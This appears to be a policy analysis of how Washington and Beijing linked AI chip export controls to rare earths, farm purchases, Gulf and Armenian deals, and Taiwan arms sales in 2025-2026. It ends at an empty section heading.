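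The other explanation is domestic politics. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that US investigators were looking into whether a woman alleged to have had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had helped Chinese intelligence and chip smugglers, and that Beijing denied having tried to spy on him. Huang resigned on 12 November, and officials who had wanted tighter controls suddenly had the advantage. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the press release's unusual wording as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. James Chen, a scholar of diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that the dispute looked more like "an internal power struggle" than a confrontation with China.

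The domestic reading fits better, because a government planning a trade would more likely have announced the rule after hearing what Beijing would concede to avoid it. But a control that began as security policy can later be used in bargaining, as the H20 ban may have been, and Beijing had good reason to treat this one as negotiable. There is also some doubt about the rule's legal basis. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and WilmerHale suggests that the new rule stretches the agency's authority under the 2018 export control law. If Beijing expects a court to strike down the rule, it will not concede much for its repeal.

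### When the minerals ban came up for renewal

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the ministry's view, Trump and Xi had reached an understanding that covered new chip controls, and Washington had broken it. No published text shows that Washington agreed to such an understanding.

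Beijing could have carried out the threat simply by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Earlier that month, it had extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to 10 January.

Analysts gave several reasons for the extension. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that it roughly matched the end of the tariff deal and left China's wider system of export controls in place. A few days earlier, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, had argued that Beijing should hold off on rare earths because reimposing those controls would wreck the truce. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV, she called Trump "Xi's best option". According to the same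 report, Beijing knew that divisions in his administration were behind the new curbs. Huang's reinstatement on 23 November, which Trump helped to secure, may also have contributed. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that Beijing's announcement came hours later, but does not claim that one caused the other.

The earlier invented example can illustrate Garcia Herrero's argument. In it, Beijing lost 3 by restricting rare earths and gained 7 if Washington released chips to end the dispute, which could be a good gamble in 2025. By November 2026 Beijing also had a truce to lose. If the truce is worth 5 to China, Beijing would lose 8 by imposing a restriction that ends it, more than the 7 it would gain even if Washington were certain to give in.

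Relations still worsened after the extension. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods to counter what it called excess manufacturing capacity. The rate matched what China had already agreed to, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, but Washington warned that it could double the tariff if trade talks collapsed. On 30 November Beijing imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their components, citing national security. Hours later three American departments warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China.

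The robot controls may be the countermeasures that Beijing had threatened, though the ministry didn't describe them that way and they apply to every country. The American warning is more clearly connected to minerals. A former senior official in the Trump administration said the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's hold on critical minerals, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. By early December Beijing had not revived the minerals ban, and Washington had not withdrawn the data-centre rule. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

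### Did chips buy farm purchases?

There is little sign that either government has traded chips for soybeans, though descriptions of a possible grand bargain often include both. In Shenzhen, Trump asked Xi to "do more for our farmers". He did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and China's account of the meeting omitted them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said Beijing wanted lower tariffs on Chinese consumer products before it bought more farm goods. The two sides had still not carried out a separate plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods.

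Tariff cuts are the natural concession to exchange for farm purchases, because a government can measure them, reverse them and explain them to exporters on both sides, which it can't do with a chip licence. The presidents may still have discussed chips in private.

### Lobbying, revenue and dependence

There are three main alternatives to linkage as an explanation of what Washington did. The first is lobbying by Nvidia, which got what it wanted on both the H20 and the H200. But Trump never approved its request to sell Blackwell chips to China, and Nvidia also lobbied unsuccessfully against the November rule, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports. Both times, Nvidia was seeking Chinese access to chips better than the H200, so lobbying may have worked only where officials already thought the risk acceptable.

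Nvidia's influence cannot explain everything in the table. The company had no obvious stake in the design software, which other companies sell, or in the rule on subsidiaries, which covered many goods besides chips. Those two concessions make much more sense as trades for rare earths. Lobbying explains the H200 case best, because it is the only one in which Nvidia pushed hard and Beijing seems to have given nothing.

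Money is a weaker explanation. A 15 per cent share of $50 million in H20 sales is $7.5 million, and a 25 per cent charge on $2.4 billion would raise at most $600 million. Officials may have expected more. On Nvidia's estimate of $15 billion in lost H20 revenue, the government's share would have been $2.25 billion. But the administration agreed to resume H20 sales in July and announced the revenue share in August, so the money can't easily have been the reason for that decision. It could have been a reason for allowing H200 sales, because Trump announced those sales and the charge together.

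Lutnick's hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology also fits the H200. When Kessler defended the new policy in January, he said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" and didn't mention rare earths. Trump suggested in November that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Officials who wanted China to keep buying American chips, but never the most advanced ones, would plan sales roughly this way.

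Beijing acted as though it believed this explanation. It let in enough H200s to help its biggest companies but limited imports to protect the market for Chinese chips, so the policy has created little dependence so far. In August Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China for the following quarter. The $2.4 billion it then earned was about 2 per cent of its total revenue, whereas China had accounted for 13 per cent before the H20 ban.

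### Who paid, and for how long?

The simplest test is to compare the position before the bargaining began with the position now.

| | January 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China | Allowed | Need a licence |
| H200 sales to China | Banned | Licensed, with a 25 per cent charge; Nvidia not shipping |
| Renting advanced chips abroad | Largely open to Chinese companies | Supplying a data centre needs a licence above about 750 chips |
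| US rule on affiliates | Did not exist | Shelved under the truce |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers | Banned | Ban suspended to 27 January |
| Seven rare earths | No special licence | Licence introduced in April 2025 |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth controls | Did not exist | Suspended to 10 January |

Neither government clearly won this exchange. China can now buy a better chip than before, at least on paper, but it has lost much of its freedom to rent chips. If Washington enforces the rental rule, that loss probably outweighs the gain, because rented chips can include Blackwells. American buyers can get gallium again, but American factories now depend on Chinese licences for some rare earths, and a further set of controls could return in January.

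For much of the period, though, Washington made concessions to prevent harm. In 2025 it needed magnets, so it reversed a control that it had imposed three months earlier and called necessary for security. It then went at least nine months without adding a Chinese company to its blacklist. Bloomberg, in a report on the November extension carried by The Straits Times, said that China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down in 2025. In a warning to companies, Washington accused Beijing of having "weaponised" rare earths.

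Washington also cut tariffs that it had raised that spring, and Beijing may have valued this more than anything to do with chips. Beijing's leverage did not always work. In November 2026 Washington imposed a control that China's commerce ministry said broke the leaders' understanding, and Beijing responded by extending its minerals suspension. China's leverage also varies by mineral. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025 but only 36 per cent of its mined antimony, so American buyers could more easily find other sources of antimony than of gallium.

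Washington gained time, but in shrinking amounts. The first truce ran for a year. The September 2026 summit in Washington produced only a short extension, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026), and the minerals suspension of November lasts two months. The time is useful if American companies and their allies use it to build mines and refineries outside China. In November 2025 Tom's Hardware reported that none of the Western projects then under way was likely to reach a large scale within twelve months, and that a real change in supply was probably years off. Until supply changes, Beijing can keep asking for concessions each time a suspension runs out.

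## Chip access in deals with the Gulf states and other partners

The United States also uses chips in deals with governments it counts as partners. Since May 2025 it has approved large sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Armenia, often while the buyer was promising investment, helping in a war or making peace with a neighbour. If chips are becoming a routine bargaining tool in American diplomacy, the pattern should be clearest in these deals, because selling to partners raises weaker security objections than selling to China.

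### The United Arab Emirates

When President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest facility of its kind outside the United States, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing the one-gigawatt computing cluster at its centre, Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American firms. A preliminary deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, according to TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg.

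The first US approvals were much smaller. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that the first licences, in October 2025, covered several billion dollars' worth of chips but went to American customers such as Oracle. They came after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. On 19 November, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department let G42 itself buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's top-end Blackwell chip. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, so this allowance would fill about 7 per cent of the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE.

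In July 2026 Washington went much further by allowing Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Other companies there can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Department must decide within 30 days, much faster than the typical licence review in CSIS's survey.

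In the rule, BIS justifies this treatment partly by the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It also cites US-UAE trade and Emirati investment in the United States. This linkage is unusually open because BIS put the unrelated reasons in a published regulation, whereas Bessent and Lutnick described the magnets deal with China in interviews.

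Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that Emirati officials asked the White House for the new status again after the war began. By then the UAE had a strong claim to American gratitude, since it had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. But the chips look more like a reward than part of an agreed exchange, because the UAE probably did not fight to get them. It had lobbied against starting the war and changed its position after Iranian drones hit it hard.

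None of these announcements gives a figure for chips delivered to the UAE.

### Saudi Arabia

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same 35,000-chip allowance as G42 on the same day. Hancock notes that the approval came hours after Trump hosted Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum. Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, while Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* puts its expected need at 400,000 over four years. The allowance covers about 6 per cent of the first figure and 9 per cent of the second.

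Humain's chief executive said the first shipment arrived before the end of 2025 but did not give its size, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more chips and 84 megawatts of capacity. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

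The evidence of linkage is weaker than for the UAE. The Commerce Department's statement mentions the two countries' AI partnership but no investment commitment. Officials may have timed the announcement to please the visiting crown prince without making the approval depend on anything he promised.

### Armenia and Kazakhstan

Armenia is the clearest case of Washington using chips to get a diplomatic result. American negotiators promised to authorise chip sales to help bring Armenia into a peace deal with Azerbaijan after decades of conflict, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal* (Ostiller, 2026). In June 2025, the team of Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, drew up a memo proposing export licences for Firebird, an American company planning a data centre in Armenia. Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty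 in Washington that August.

The first licence for the Armenian project came in November 2025, after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan personally asked Trump to speed it up, according to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project ‘Confidently’ Moving Forward* (2025). Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* reports that Washington licensed another 41,000 GB300s in February 2026, bringing the project's total to 50,000. The developers expect to install about 70,000 by the end of 2027.

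People involved in the deal give the chips considerable credit. Kristina Kvien, then the American ambassador, called them a very important piece of the puzzle, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*. Senator Steve Daines said that getting them was "a crucial political win" for Pashinyan. However, Kvien had promoted the sale, and chips were only one of several inducements. JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips* explains that Azerbaijan received different ones, including the suspension of Section 907, a restriction on American aid. A year after the summit, the treaty was still unsigned, although the two countries had begun to trade.

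Kazakhstan is a weaker case. In November 2025 Trump announced that it would join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states had strengthened ties with Israel. The International Trade Administration's *C5+1 Commercial Deal Zone Announcements* (2025) lists a memorandum for up to $2 billion of advanced AI chips among the deals from that month's meeting with Central Asian leaders. The Yorktown Institute's *How Kazakhstan Won Trump’s Washington* includes an AI data hub with Nvidia and Firebird and joint ventures in critical minerals among the "rewards" for Kazakhstan's diplomacy.

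A memorandum does not authorise chip exports, and "rewards" is one think tank's interpretation of events. The Washington Institute's *Kazakhstan and the Abraham Accords in the Critical Minerals Hedging Game* suggests that the aim of joining may have been new mineral supply chains. Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Joins Abraham Accords as Trump Seeks Expansion* (2025) points out that joining was also largely symbolic, because Kazakhstan had already had diplomatic relations with Israel for many years. If Washington did offer chips in exchange, it gained little that it did not already have.

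### Which conditions concern the chips?

| Buyer | Conditions on the chips | Commitments or services on other matters |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Security and reporting requirements; licence-free sales only to approved users | Investment in the United States; help in the war against Iran |
| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting requirements | None stated |
| Armenia | Licence terms not published | Provisional peace with Azerbaijan |
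| Kazakhstan | None known; memorandum only | Abraham Accords; critical minerals |

The Commerce Department called its requirements for G42 and Humain "rigorous" but did not list them. It was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the approvals. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, asked the department to publish the terms, including those on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* similarly complains that nobody has said what happens to the licences for Armenia if the peace agreement fails.

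The best-documented limits on Chinese access apply everywhere. According to Mondaq, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has its ultimate parent there, even if the chips are going to the UAE. The November 2026 rule on renting out computing power also applies worldwide.

Checks on diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to a forbidden user, are less clear. The July rule controls who may receive chips in the UAE but does not require anyone to verify where the chips go afterwards. It has a column for the addresses of G42 and Core42, but BIS left it blank. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and works with Emirati authorities to monitor trade, so some checking may happen outside the rule.

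One condition is hard to classify as either a security measure or an unrelated concession. G42 and Core42 lose their licence-free access on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or get BIS to renew it. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export-control experts said they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how to meet it. The requirement could reduce the risk of diversion if it means American control over who enters the data centres and uses the chips, but not if G42 can comply just by registering in an American state. A forced sale to American investors could also be mainly a way to acquire a valuable company.

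### Did Washington get enough?

Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that the UAE was a great partner against Iran but doubts that this shows it can keep a data centre secure. He objects partly that Washington accepted the wrong kind of concession for the chips. Suppose that chips sold to a partner do the United States no harm if they stay secure, but 4 units of harm if they end up serving China. An investment worth 1 unit justifies the sale only if the chance of that harm is below 25 per cent. A larger investment would justify a larger risk, but reducing the risk would require better security. Earlier administrations worried mainly about leaks to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Emirati airstrikes on Iran are little evidence that the UAE can prevent such leaks.

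The investment may also be worth less than it sounds. The July rule describes the UAE as a source of foreign investment "valued at over $1 trillion", but Semafor calls a sum of that size a pledge, and the Wall Street Journal puts the pledge at $1.4 trillion. Some of the money would probably have come without any chips, so Washington should count only the extra investment that chip access brings.

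Democrats in Congress also suspect a private payment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49 per cent stake. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the chip decision could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Kessler of BIS said he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company. The Journal's report does not show that the investment influenced the rule. But the investment makes it harder for outsiders to trust the administration's judgement that the country got a good deal, the problem Musgrave raised about presidents who link issues for their own advantage.

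Defenders of the sales reply that partners could buy Chinese chips instead. The Middle East Institute argues that clear rules for buying American chips would encourage emerging markets to choose them over Chinese ones, and Bessent gave a similar reason for selling the H20. Switching to Chinese chips is plausible for a country that wants a few thousand, but much less so for the UAE, which hopes to import 500,000 a year, because Huawei was not making enough chips even for China in 2025.

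G42's behaviour also suggests that it sees no good substitute for American chips. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. A company that could easily buy what it needed from Huawei would have little reason to consider giving up control. Washington could therefore probably have asked for more, most obviously stronger and more public security terms.

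The sales also have benefits that investment figures don't measure. American companies will use many of the chips, as Oracle's licences and Humain's unnamed customer show, and the Middle East Institute expects those companies to serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf. Other critics still dislike having so much advanced computing power abroad, where Washington has less control over it in a crisis.

### Selling to a partner and selling to a rival

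In the earlier example, the United States lost 4 by giving China access to chips. It might lose 1 by giving a partner the same access, or nothing if American companies do most of the computing. An unrelated concession worth 2 would then be worth accepting from the UAE but not from China. Even if the Gulf deals turn out well, they will not show that Washington should trade chips for magnets or soybeans with Beijing.

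A failed bargain also does less damage. If Armenia and Azerbaijan never sign their treaty, the United States will have strengthened a small country that does not threaten it. Washington can use the April 2027 deadline to stop further sales to G42, though it cannot recover the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

These deals make it harder to convince China that access to chips is not negotiable. Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia executive who helped build the company's ties with Armenia, said that "chip diplomacy is front and center" for the Trump administration. Beijing can read in an American regulation that investment and help in a war counted in a buyer's favour, and may conclude that Washington would sell for a better offer. This adds to the credibility problem that the H20 deal already created.

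BIS could have avoided some of this by giving different reasons for the same decision. In its July rule, it also praises the UAE's own export controls and its work against illicit procurement. If BIS had relied on those reasons alone and published the security terms, it could have told any other government how to qualify. Partners with good safeguards but little money to invest now have reason to wonder whether those safeguards are enough, and rich partners could reasonably expect to negotiate over the safeguards required of them.

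## Taiwan in the same bargain

The Gulf states and Armenia negotiated for themselves when they sought American chips, but Taiwan would not take part in the talks if Washington and Beijing bargained over it, even though it makes most of the chips in question. It produces more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors through TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China*. Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory, but Taiwan governs itself, rejects the claim and buys American weapons for its defence.

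A concession over Taiwan could change how much power each government has over chips, which a tariff cut or a soybean purchase would not. Washington can offer or withhold advanced chips largely because TSMC follows American export rules. If Beijing controlled Taiwan, or had enough influence over its government, it could decide whether TSMC kept following them. It could also stop TSMC from supplying Nvidia, which would leave Washington with far fewer chips to bargain with. Beijing might not gain working factories, because TSMC depends on Dutch machines and American software, and their makers could stop supporting it.

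### What could be traded for what

Washington could offer chip access in return for Chinese restraint towards Taiwan, such as fewer military exercises near the island or a promise not to attack it. Taiwan's forces can count Chinese ships and aircraft every month, so Washington could release chips in small batches while the numbers stayed below an agreed level. A promise not to attack would be much more valuable, but if Beijing broke it, Washington would find out too late to withhold the chips. Alperovitch could understand trading chips for that promise but doubted that Beijing would ever make it, and neither government is known to have proposed such a trade in 2026.

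Chip sales might encourage some restraint from Beijing even without a promise, because a war would cut off supply to Chinese companies that relied on chips from Taiwan. Beijing's limits on H200 imports have kept that reliance small.

In a different kind of trade, Washington would give Beijing something it wants on Taiwan in return for a concession elsewhere, such as rare earths or farm purchases. Washington could delay an arms sale or change how it describes Taiwan's status. American officials say that the United States does "not support" Taiwan independence, and Beijing wants them to say that the United States "opposes" it. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) reports that Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, expects China would use the change to undermine Taiwan's confidence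 in American support. Washington would lose nothing immediately by adopting the new wording, but a later president who went back to the old wording would seem to be provoking China.

Taiwan can also bargain for itself by offering to invest in American factories in return for lower tariffs. Tom's Hardware reports that a trade deal from early 2026 commits Taiwanese firms to investing more than $500 billion in the American semiconductor industry. TSMC is already building $165 billion worth of factories in Arizona. Taiwan is a party to this kind of deal and can refuse it, which is not true of the other two trades.

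The investment still affects Taiwan's security. Taiwanese officials speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will defend the island because they need its chips. As production moves to Arizona, the United States would have a supply of chips that did not depend on Taiwan. It would then lose less from a war over the island, and Beijing might expect it to fight less hard. This shift will be slow, because factories take years to build and legal restrictions keep the most advanced production in Taiwan.

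### The arms package and three summits

The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 directs Washington to provide the weapons Taiwan needs for an adequate defence. President Reagan's Six Assurances of 1982 include a promise not to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan. As the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* points out, Congress never wrote the assurances into law, so a president can break that promise without violating a statute.

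The Trump administration approved an $11 billion arms sale in December 2025, the largest ever to Taiwan. In January Congress informally cleared a second package of about $14 billion, which includes Patriot interceptors and other air defences. The White House had not sent Congress the required formal notification by 9 November, when the German Marshall Fund published its analysis.

Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing in May. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington mishandled it. Fortune (2026) reports that the American account did not mention Taiwan directly. But Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed the arms sales "in great detail", and told Fox News that he was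 holding the second package "in abeyance" and that it was "a very good negotiating chip". The German Marshall Fund considers this at odds with the spirit of the Six Assurances, which seems too mild a judgment if he did discuss the sales in detail.

Trump also said that month, "I'm not looking to have somebody go independent." China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a stronger American position. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), he said China's "impression" was that the United States does not "agree with or accept" Taiwan's moving towards independence. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that American policy was unchanged. DW (2026) reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry thanked Trump for the sales he had already approved and called them "a form of joint deterrence".

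On 15 September, nine days before Xi was due at the White House, Kyodo News reported that Beijing had warned Washington that Xi might not meet Trump if the United States approved new arms for Taiwan, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Washington approved no new arms, and Xi made the visit. At the meeting, he publicly urged Trump for the first time to oppose Taiwan independence, a request China had made privately in 2025. The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the visit, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

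Taipei was relieved after the Trump-Xi summit. Wang Hung-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026), said that Xi had apparently not raised arms sales directly and that "many things we thought would be very bad didn't happen". David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, told CNBC that policy had not changed and that "we don't support independence".

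Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026) reported the same wording from Trump himself after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying he told Xi that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* noted that the White House had issued no account of its own that day, so this attribution relies on the Chinese account.

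The next day the head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, Chiu Chui-cheng, said that initial checks had found the reports untrue and that it was up to Washington to explain. The source is Global Times, which is hostile to his government. If he said this, the denial is puzzling, because Perdue had used almost the same words on television in September. The opposition Kuomintang, which favours dialogue with Beijing, called Trump's remark a warning to the government. Ma Wen-chun, one of its legislators, conceded that Washington had said such things before but thought Washington now cared more about cooperation with China.

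Some Chinese scholars attached more significance to the statement. Zheng Jian of Xiamen University told Global Times that American officials had mostly given such assurances in private and were now repeating them in public. But this assurance became public because Beijing published it. Even by Beijing's account, Trump kept to the old American formula and did not use the word Xi had asked for in September.

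Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said after the Shenzhen meeting that he doubted the two leaders had reached any agreement on Taiwan. He expected any announcement on the $14 billion package to take at least another month, and possibly to come only after the December summit in Florida, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*.

### Did Washington trade Taiwan for anything?

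Trump's words show that he regarded the package as leverage over Beijing, but not what he wanted for it, and no report names a Chinese concession in return. If Kyodo was right, holding the package back may have secured the meetings themselves. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) expected the same reasoning to apply in the autumn, since the presidents were due to meet twice more that year.

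The administration instead says that American forces need the weapons. In May the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that the government had paused the sale to make sure it had enough munitions for the war with Iran. Zee News' *Big win for China* reports that American forces had used up thousands of missiles in that war, including many Patriot interceptors, which makes the explanation credible for part of the package. Yet Cao also said that the United States had "plenty", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that others had overstated the problem. Notifying Congress does not transfer any missiles, so a shortage explains a slow delivery better than it explains ten months without a notification.

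Washington has also delayed arms for Taiwan before. The German Marshall Fund counts four major disruptions in 21 years and says American worries about cooperation with Beijing were often the cause. The three earlier pauses all ended before the current US chip controls began in 2022, so the present one could also have a cause other than chips.

Timing is the only evidence that Washington traded chips and Taiwan against each other. In December 2025 Trump allowed H200 sales to China and his administration approved the record arms sale to Taiwan. In November 2026 Washington restricted China's remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while it was still holding back the second arms package. Both times Beijing got something it disliked on one issue and something it liked, or might have liked, on the other. Washington may have meant one to make the other easier for Beijing to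 accept, but no official has described a connection. Nvidia's lobbying explains the H200 decision at least as well, and domestic politics explains the November rule.

Beijing also links Taiwan to other issues, openly but in general terms. Wang Yi said in May that Taiwan "affects the entire relationship", and that if Washington handled it properly the two countries could put more energy into cooperation. He did not mention chips, but a Chinese negotiator could apply the same principle to them or to an AI agreement.

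### The case for including Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would undo most of what the two governments might agree about chips. Factories in a war zone would stop shipping, so Washington could not deliver the chips it had promised, and American developers would run short too. An AI agreement would probably also collapse, because neither government would let the other's inspectors into its data centres during a war, and each would want the most capable military AI it could build. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Any such guardrails depend on peace in the Taiwan Strait, so a negotiator could reasonably want the text to protect that peace.

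The size of the possible loss strengthens the argument. Suppose a war would be a loss of 400 for the United States on the scale of the earlier examples, in which giving China chip access was a loss of 4. Lowering the chance of war by one percentage point would then offset the loss from chip access. If China accepted limits that lowered the chance by two points, the United States would gain 4 overall, even without getting rare earths, soybeans or restrictions on AI.

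Such limits need not address who owns Taiwan. The two militaries could give notice of large exercises, or keep a line open between commanders. In May, Xi called peace across the strait the "biggest common denominator" between the two countries, which gives them at least a shared phrase to start from. But preventing an accidental war benefits both sides, so Beijing might accept these measures without getting chips in return.

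Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, starts from the same facts and reaches a different conclusion. In September he said the United States had an important interest in selling Taiwan arms and allowing Taiwan's semiconductor industry to "continue contributing to the world". In his view, the arms protect the chip industry. The damage a war would do is therefore as good a reason to arm Taiwan as to bargain with Beijing, and the choice depends on which would do more to prevent a war.

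### The case against

Whether Beijing attacks depends partly on how well Taiwan could defend itself and partly on whether Beijing expects the United States to help. An arms delay leaves Taiwan with fewer interceptors and shows Beijing that Washington will trade away some of its support. If Washington gave up an arms sale for soybeans, China could fairly ask what it would give up for something bigger. In the example above, a delay that raised the chance of war by two points would mean a loss of 8 for the United States, more than the 6 it gained from secure rare earths. Nobody can measure a two-point change, so officials could make this mistake without ever finding out.

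The German Marshall Fund says China already treats the hold as proof that it has a say over the timing of American arms sales. It says the delay has also slowed Taiwan's military build-up, sharpened a political fight there over defence spending and made American allies in the region doubt Washington's commitments. It expects that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when Washington lifts it, and it wants the administration to resume sales soon with a small batch of arms.

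Using the package as a threat may work no better than using it as a gift. In August, observers quoted in The Star's *US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal* (2026) said Trump might be "miscalculating" if he tried to use it to pressure Beijing. He would be threatening to carry out a sale that American law already treats as necessary for Taiwan's defence, so he would have to leave Taiwan short of weapons to keep the threat available.

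Taiwan could also make chip controls harder to enforce. Huawei has obtained parts from TSMC through front companies, and stopping that requires help from Taiwanese officials and TSMC. If they believed Washington had bargained away the island's security, they might put less effort into enforcing the controls. There is no sign of this yet, and TSMC has strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the United States.

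The most direct damage would be to an AI agreement, because tying it to Taiwan would expose it to every dispute over the island. Arms sales to Taiwan and Chinese military exercises are both frequent, and either could lead one government to accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Inspectors might then lose access to data centres over a matter unrelated to AI. Carter similarly shelved SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although neither side had broken the treaty's terms.

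Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious crisis in the strait each year. A linked agreement that ended with any such crisis would have about a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years. A separate agreement with an even chance of surviving each crisis would have about a 59 per cent chance.

The presidents have already adopted a broad formula that could create this problem even without a formal link. In May they agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability", and in November to draw up an action plan for it. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations quoted a warning that Beijing could present American efforts to deter conflict as a violation of the new framework. If the plan covered both AI and Taiwan, China could respond to an arms sale by suspending its part on AI and saying that Washington had broken the plan first. Leaving Taiwan out of the text would not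 save an AI agreement if there were a war, but it would give both governments less excuse to abandon the agreement over an arms sale.

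## Can a chip bargain be kept separate in practice?

Leaving Taiwan out of an AI agreement protects Taiwan only if both governments then keep the two issues separate, and the same is true of chips. Supporters of separation believe disciplined governments can do this. Critics reply that Washington and Beijing already link every issue, so a government that refuses to bargain over chips only gives up its say in the terms.

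Part of the disagreement is about what separation means. Washington can refuse on its own to trade chips for soybeans, but it cannot stop a dispute over chips from spreading to minerals or AI safety, because Beijing chooses how to respond. Congress can add conditions that neither president wants, and the presidents can link the issues again at a summit. The two governments' 2026 arrangement offers some evidence on all three problems.

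### The AI dialogue and the Board of Trade

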